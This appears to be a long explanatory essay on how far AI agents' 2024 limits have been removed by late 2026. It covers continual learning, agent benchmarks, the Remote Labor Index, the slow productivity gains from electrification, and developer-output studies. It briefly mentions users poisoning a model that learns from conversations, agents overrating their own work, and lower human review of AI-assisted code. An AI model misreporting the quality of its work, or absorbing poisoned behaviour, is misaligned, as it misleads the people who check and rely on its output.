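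Even if a model could use a million-token context perfectly, it would hold only about four weeks of thinking at Aschenbrenner's rate of 240,000 tokens per working week. Documents and screenshots would fill the context sooner.

Agents therefore need notes. The usual method was compaction, in which the model summarises its work when the context fills up, then continues from the summary. Each summary can omit something important, such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's coding agent Codex now has an experimental option that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across context windows and search the earlier ones. Chatbots similarly store facts about a user in a separate database. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos.

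Changing the weights is harder because a network stores different things in the same numbers. Training it on something new can overwrite what it knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce this by mixing old material with the new, or by freezing the model and training a small set of extra weights on top, a method called LoRA. LoRA works for small adjustments but not for large new skills. Letting a public model learn from every conversation is also risky, because malicious users could teach it to behave badly.

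### Patel's case for a real deficit

Patel's main argument in June 2025 was about learning. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to help produce his podcast, and rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors had become very good by noticing what worked and thinking about what his audience liked. With a model, he could only rewrite the instructions.

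He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes better instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. No instructions would be good enough, because playing depends on many small adjustments that cannot be put into words.

Patel acknowledged that models learn within a session. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its later suggestions improved, but the improvement did not carry over to the next session. Summaries did not solve the problem. After Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacted a session into a summary, it would sometimes undo an optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it. He concluded that if AI progress had stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He put even odds on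 AI learning on the job as well as people do by 2032.

If he is right, this limit differs from having to answer without thinking, because a better prompt or an extra tool cannot remove it. The model would still have no way to improve from experience.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the difference is one of degree. People at work notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning does something similar. Greenblatt said that models judged their own work less reliably and learned less from each attempt, but that both abilities were improving. Greenblatt also thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix Patel's podcast problem, and that something else held back most useful work.

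The reply answers Patel's claim that such training is unlike human learning, but leaves much of his practical complaint unanswered. A developer can collect thousands of graded attempts at a coding task, while a podcast host may have a few dozen edited episodes and no automatic way to grade them.

A co-author of AI 2027 gave a 50% chance that the problem would be solved by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up research. In the scenario, developers start clumsily, by fine-tuning a model on new experience every week and later every day. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that existing techniques for learning through the weights might be close to sufficient if they scale.

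Others doubted that the weights need to change. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted that better notes and better use of long contexts would make a mundane form of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expected continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

### Tests of learning from experience

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested learning without changes to the weights. Its 20 text games have hidden and often absurd rules, so that models cannot rely on what they already know. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times. The learning gain is the average score in the last two or three rounds minus the average in the first two or three.

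| Player | Peak score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between rounds | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 with full records of earlier rounds | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode, a scaffold with files and tools | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| Top-scoring people | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |

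Claude Opus 5 did not improve when nothing was carried over, so the gains in the next two rows come from stored experience and how the scaffold uses it. In OpenCode, the best models improved about as much as the top-scoring people. This is good evidence that notes can support real learning, but it covers only a few rounds and rules that fit in a sentence or two, and it does not test the saxophone problem.

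The games do support Patel's complaint about summaries. With the model Kimi K3, keeping complete records beat every method that summarized experience as lessons, though the results for Claude Opus 5 were mixed. After one combination failed in a gem-making game, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task has five assignments in the same job, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The agents carried over their notes but no changes to their weights. Even with feedback and a second chance after each failure, the best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

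These totals are weaker evidence about learning than they seem. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would finish 0.75^5, or about 24%, of the tasks. It would pass about 46% of all assignments, because each failure also locks the later ones. These figures almost exactly match the actual results. To show whether experience helped, researchers would have to compare agents with and without their notes, as Li and colleagues did with the games.

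*Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that agents receive enough feedback during ordinary work to learn from it, even with frozen weights. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) states that current agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments". Both can be true, since useful notes may accumulate for a while and then become outdated or hard to search.

Research on changing the weights is at an earlier stage. Google's Titans adds a small memory network that updates itself when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning method changes some weights quickly and others slowly. HOPE, the model built to demonstrate it, had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less.

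Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that developers would release something they called continual learning, but that human-level learning would take another five to ten years. The year's results look more like Patel's prediction. Agents have better notes and searchable records, but nobody has shown an agent that improves over months the way a good employee does.

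### Knowing the user and the company

The last handicap Aschenbrenner named was models' lack of personal and company context. In 2024, a typical chatbot had a short standing instruction and whatever the user pasted in. An agent can now search a company's documents, use its software and read stored notes on a user's preferences. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to include only the context that matters in its output, and says the model follows a company's templates and matches a user's writing style.

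Most of this progress came from scaffolds that fetch information and from models that use it better. But scaffolds can fetch only what someone has written down. A new employee learns from colleagues which client needs a phone call instead of an email, while an agent that searches the company's files may find no record of this.

### The remote worker and the Remote Labor Index

All five improvements were supposed to lead to a "drop-in remote worker". The most direct test so far is the Remote Labor Index, which Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, launched in October 2025. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the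 professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's.

At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 6 of 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 38 (15.8%). With only 240 projects, chance could move the later score by four or five points either way, which is too little to explain a sixfold rise.

The rise came from both better models and a better setup. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. For the new results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a budget of $50 ($150 for Claude Fable 5), up to 24 hours per project, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, a second agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes.

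The published ranking includes no older model in the new setup, so the setup's exact contribution is unknown. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same kind of scaffold that Claude Fable 5 used, so the newer model probably accounts for much of the last doubling, though its higher price per token also required a larger budget.

The failures do not match Aschenbrenner's list well. At launch, evaluators found amateurish quality in 45.6% of failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. Success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer, so enabling agents to work alone for longer would not fix most of the problems. Agents also lacked skills he did not list, such as judging whether a drawing looks professional. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude 3D model that did not match it.

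The test is also easier than a real job because it leaves out projects that require talking to clients and provides all the necessary files with each brief. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that such tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of whole professions. But the projects lean towards visual and audio work, where models are weaker than in software. An AI remote worker for programming could therefore arrive well before one for architecture.

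As of late 2026, the general remote worker that Aschenbrenner described does not exist. An agent that fails five out of six self-contained commissions cannot take over all remote jobs. However, the latest score predates GPT-6 Astra, and Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year away.

### What removed each limit

The gains since 2024 seem to have come more from expensive new training than from cheaply releasing abilities that models already had. Reasoning came closest to a cheap release, because a small amount of reinforcement learning produced the first large gain. In computer use, scaffolds showed in 2025 that models could do more than their scores suggested, but models passed the human score on OSWorld after developers had trained them on screens and software. That training was expensive and gave the models new information, so computer use fails two of the tests for a handicap.

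Scaffolds did the most to give models memory and company context, though both limits partly remain. Base models also improved throughout this period, which probably helped with all five limits, so the last column of the table lists only the main visible cause of each change.

| Handicap in 2024 | Late 2026 | Status | Main means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little thinking before answering | Leading models reason by default | Removed | Reinforcement learning |
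| No computer use | Above the human score on OSWorld, weaker on harder professional work | Partly removed | Training on screens and software, with early help from scaffolds |
| Only short exchanges | Half of well-specified 27-hour tasks completed | Partly removed | Reinforcement learning and scaffolds |
| No personal or company context | Access to files, software and stored preferences, but not to unwritten knowledge | Partly removed | Scaffolds and better use of long contexts |
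| No long-term memory: facts and notes | Searchable records across sessions | Partly removed | Scaffolds |
| No long-term memory: skills learned on the job | Weights stay frozen in ordinary use | Remaining | None yet at scale |

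## Why firms gain later than models improve

Thomas Edison opened power stations in New York and London in 1881, and factories began running machines on electric motors about two years later. American manufacturing did not become much more productive until the 1920s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers, which firms had been buying for decades, had raised measured productivity so little. AI may follow the same pattern, with models improving well before the firms that use them become more productive.

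### The electric motor

In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) restates his early figures for factories. The last two rows of the table come from *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003).

| Year | Electric share of mechanical power in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
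| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Homes adopted electricity no faster. Only 3% had electric light by 1900, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), which quotes David's 1990 paper at length.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. When owners first added electric motors, they kept the shafts and belts. In this "group drive" system, each motor turned a section of shaft that served several machines. The building stayed the same, so the gains were small.

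The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, factories could be light, single-storey buildings. Engineers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them and rewire one department without shutting down the rest. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to the labour and capital used) grew by less than 1% a year for three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

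Factory owners had sensible reasons to wait. David blamed the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Electricity also stayed expensive for a long time. Its real price fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. And it took a generation of architects and electrical engineers to work out the new design for each kind of factory.

Motors explain only part of the surge. After mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages relative to other prices rose to 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier, and employers became more careful about whom they hired and how they used their workers. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of the 1990 paper, reports a statistical link between about half of the speed-up and motors on individual machines. David warned against using this history as a timetable, because a later technology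 may not spread along the same curve.

### Inventors and users who wait for each other

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg used the term "general-purpose technology" for inventions such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer chip. Such a technology has uses in many industries, keeps improving, and makes its users' inventions more valuable. In a passage that David and Wright quote, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe it as opening up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions". The electric motor gave its users such an opportunity, and they invented the single-storey factory.

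Both sides may hold back from investing because each side's work depends on the other's. Suppose a motor maker has to spend $10 million on better motors, and factory owners have to spend $10 million on new buildings. If both invest, each side earns $15 million, a profit of $5 million. If only one invests, it earns $4 million, a loss of $6 million. Both would be better off if they both invested, but neither wants to invest first.

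AI developers have spent tens of billions of dollars on computing clusters without waiting for their customers. Customers have more reason to wait, because the adaptations they make this year may be useless once the next model arrives.

Such technologies normally start slowly. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date the electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and the information technology era from 1971, and find that productivity growth tended to be lower in both than at other times. Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that a new technology is unimportant, though they are not evidence that it is important either, since a useless technology would also produce them.

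### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay comes from how statisticians measure productivity. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to train staff, rewrite procedures and reorganise its records. These complementary investments create assets that raise output for years, but national accounts largely miss them. In the model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), statisticians underestimate productivity growth while firms build these assets, because they count the spending but not the assets it creates. When the assets later raise output, statisticians overestimate productivity growth because they leave the assets out of the inputs.

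Take an invented company with 100 employees, who together cost $10 million a year and produce $10 million of output. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and redesign the company's work around AI agents. In the third year they return, and the company sells $12 million. The redesign has cost $2 million in staff time, and using it costs the company 30% of that a year, or $0.6 million, in interest and wear. Corrected productivity counts the redesign as output while employees are building it and as an input once the company is using it:

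corrected productivity = (sales + new assets) ÷ (labour + use of assets)

| Year | Sales | New assets | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10m | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | $9m | $1m | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | $9m | $1m | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | $12m | none | 1.20 | 1.13 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by a third, which gives the J shape. Corrected productivity rises by 13% without ever falling.

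Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar correction for computer hardware and software in the United States. Their corrected level of total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017.

A manager or forecaster can't use the J-curve to tell whether a particular investment will pay off. If the agents in the example had turned out useless, the first two years would have looked the same. The curve also doesn't explain all of the delay, because the company really did wait two years for its extra sales.

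### The case for a jump in value

Aschenbrenner agreed that the models of the next few years would need a lot of this investment. In Situational Awareness, he wrote that they would take "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work to change workflows and build infrastructure, but he expected the drop-in remote worker he forecast to need far less. If it arrived before firms had finished integrating the earlier models, he thought much of the value of AI would arrive at once. He called this a "sonic boom" effect and thought the jump could be "somewhat discontinuous".

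The forecast could be partly self-fulfilling. Suppose a firm spends $1 million to integrate today's model, which then saves $400,000 a year, so the work pays for itself in two and a half years. If the manager expects an agent that needs no integration to arrive in two years, the work would save only $800,000 by then, and it would be better to wait. If many managers think this way, firms gain little from the intermediate models and the later jump is larger. Integrating now could still be worthwhile if the work stays useful after the agent arrives, as clean records and written procedures probably would.

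For the jump to happen, an agent must be able to acquire three things that a new employee acquires in the first months of a job:

- Context includes the company's documents, but also the unwritten knowledge that employees pick up from colleagues.
- Permissions let the agent open accounts, change records, spend money or make promises to customers. Companies have settled ways to give these to people, with contracts and laws that determine who pays for a mistake.
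- Trust usually grows with responsibility. A manager checks a new employee's early work closely, then less and less.

A company can onboard an agent once and then copy it, which is a large advantage over employees, who each need their own training. But the copies share the same faults, so a mistake that one employee might make once could appear in thousands of files on the same day. A careful company will be slower to trust such an agent, at least for work where errors are expensive.

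Even an agent that meets all these conditions would only fill a place in the existing organisation, which is closer to group drive than to unit drive. A claims department that replaces half its staff with agents, but keeps its forms, meetings and approvals, may save on wages and still take three weeks to settle a claim. Aschenbrenner could be right that the agent would be easy to add, but the largest gains might still have to wait until firms redesign their work.

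Time alone may not force that redesign, because a firm's data and procedures don't physically wear out. Steam-powered factories eventually did, and their owners then had to replace them. The online summary of David's 1990 paper lists this among the differences between dynamos and computers.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known argument against a sudden jump. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the building of products, the first use of those products and their spread through the economy. Methods can improve in months, but people and organisations adapt over years or decades. Electrification is one of their examples.

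They expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in testing partly because it used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but this made it much less useful as a warning, since the doctor already suspected an infection. Hospitals that have seen failures like this have good reason to test new tools slowly.

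Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. They cite a 2024 US survey in which about 40% of adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argued that individuals, including many doctors, were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. This is a fair objection to the idea that institutions control the first use of a technology. It is weaker on the later stages, because a doctor can consult a chatbot in private but can't redesign a hospital that way.

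Aschenbrenner accepted that social choices or regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but thought it would be enough for AI to automate AI research. That requires only a few companies to adopt it, and they are unusually eager to do so. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research supports him on this point. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay most of the economic value of AI models, but would not necessarily slow their improvement.

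AI could also do some of the integration work, for example by writing the software that connects an agent to a company's records. Electric motors could not help factory owners design their factories. This difference is probably the best reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, though the company would still have to authorize the agent to use the software.

### What AI has done to developers' output

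Software is a good place to test these ideas because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves records at every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been unreliable because many developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

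The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete a task alone. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also used interactive agents, and by 180% with all three. The table shows their combined effect at each stage of the work. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, and a release is a version packaged for users.

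| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links. Someone still has to review changes and decide what to release, so faster coding creates a queue. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. If the elasticity were 1 or more, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of reviewers. Below 1 it cannot. For a single stage, with equal weight on code and review (a choice made here for simplicity), an elasticity of 0.25 gives

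final output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

| Code | Human review | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.80 |

In this example, a firm that already writes 2.8 times as much code would gain almost nothing from a better coding agent. Increasing the firm's review capacity by half would raise final output by 45%.

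Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Public projects and app stores leave out the software that companies write for themselves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) covers some of that gap by studying 802 developers at a firm whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in the first four months of 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. New hires don't explain the rise, because the 246 developers active in both periods increased their output slightly more.

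The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is some evidence that they did not double their output by submitting broken code. It is weaker evidence that the extra changes were useful, since nobody needs to revert a harmless change that no customer wanted. Developers who know that managers are counting pull requests can also split their work into smaller ones. Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold over a period in which pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

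The two studies are consistent, since pull requests come in the middle of the process, where Demirer and colleagues also found that output more than doubled. The result from He and colleagues does not show that the firm released twice as much software or earned more from it.

Users' skill seems to be another complement to AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, in a study by Daniotti and colleagues (2026), AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Inexperienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive.

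These results fit all three accounts of why value arrives late, because each predicts small gains in final output at this stage. The accounts differ on what should happen next.

| View | Prediction | What the 2026 results bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Value grows gradually, as organisations change | Human stages hold back gains even in software, where errors are usually cheap |
| J-curve | Measured productivity lags during investment, then overshoots | Little, since neither study measures firms' investment in new procedures |
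| Sonic boom | Intermediate models yield little, then a drop-in worker yields a lot | Only the claim about intermediate models |

A smaller share of the gain in coding reached releases when newer tools were included, which counts mildly against the sonic boom. If newer tools needed less human work around them, that share should have grown. In the more detailed estimates, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10% with autocomplete alone, so the gain in releases was 28% as large as the gain in commits. With all three generations of tools, it was only 17% as large. But people still have to review the work of even the autonomous agents in the study, so these agents are still intermediate models in Aschenbrenner's sense.

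### Changing the agent or changing the firm

Aschenbrenner argued that much of what held back commercial uses of AI in 2024 was the need for more unhobbling. For example, a customer service agent that forgets every conversation improves when its developer gives it a memory. But some delays within a firm can't be removed by changing the model or its scaffold. If an agent drafts a refund in ten seconds and then waits four days for a manager to approve it, the wait limits what the firm gains from the agent.

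A useful test is whether one developer can remove the limit for everyone. When OpenAI improves an agent's memory, every customer can have the improvement the same day. When an insurance company changes who may approve a claim, its competitors still have to do the same work themselves. Some cases are mixed. A developer can build a connection to a common type of database, but each company has to correct its own records before the connection is much use.

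David describes a similar confusion with the personal computer. Many large firms bought PCs and used them as terminals for their existing mainframes, which required only a small fraction of the PCs' capabilities. Faster PCs would not have helped, because those firms had not reorganised their work to use the speed.

Forecasters who count organisational limits as handicaps of the model will expect the next release to fix them, and so predict value too early. The opposite mistake is to see weak sales or productivity and conclude that the models have stopped improving. Time horizons and compute-equivalent gains measure only the AI system, so they do not show how far a firm has adapted.

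In code review, the two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart from outside the firm. A firm can release more software because its agents write code that needs less checking, or because it has decided to check less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and this rate hardly changed after early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific developers may account for most of it.
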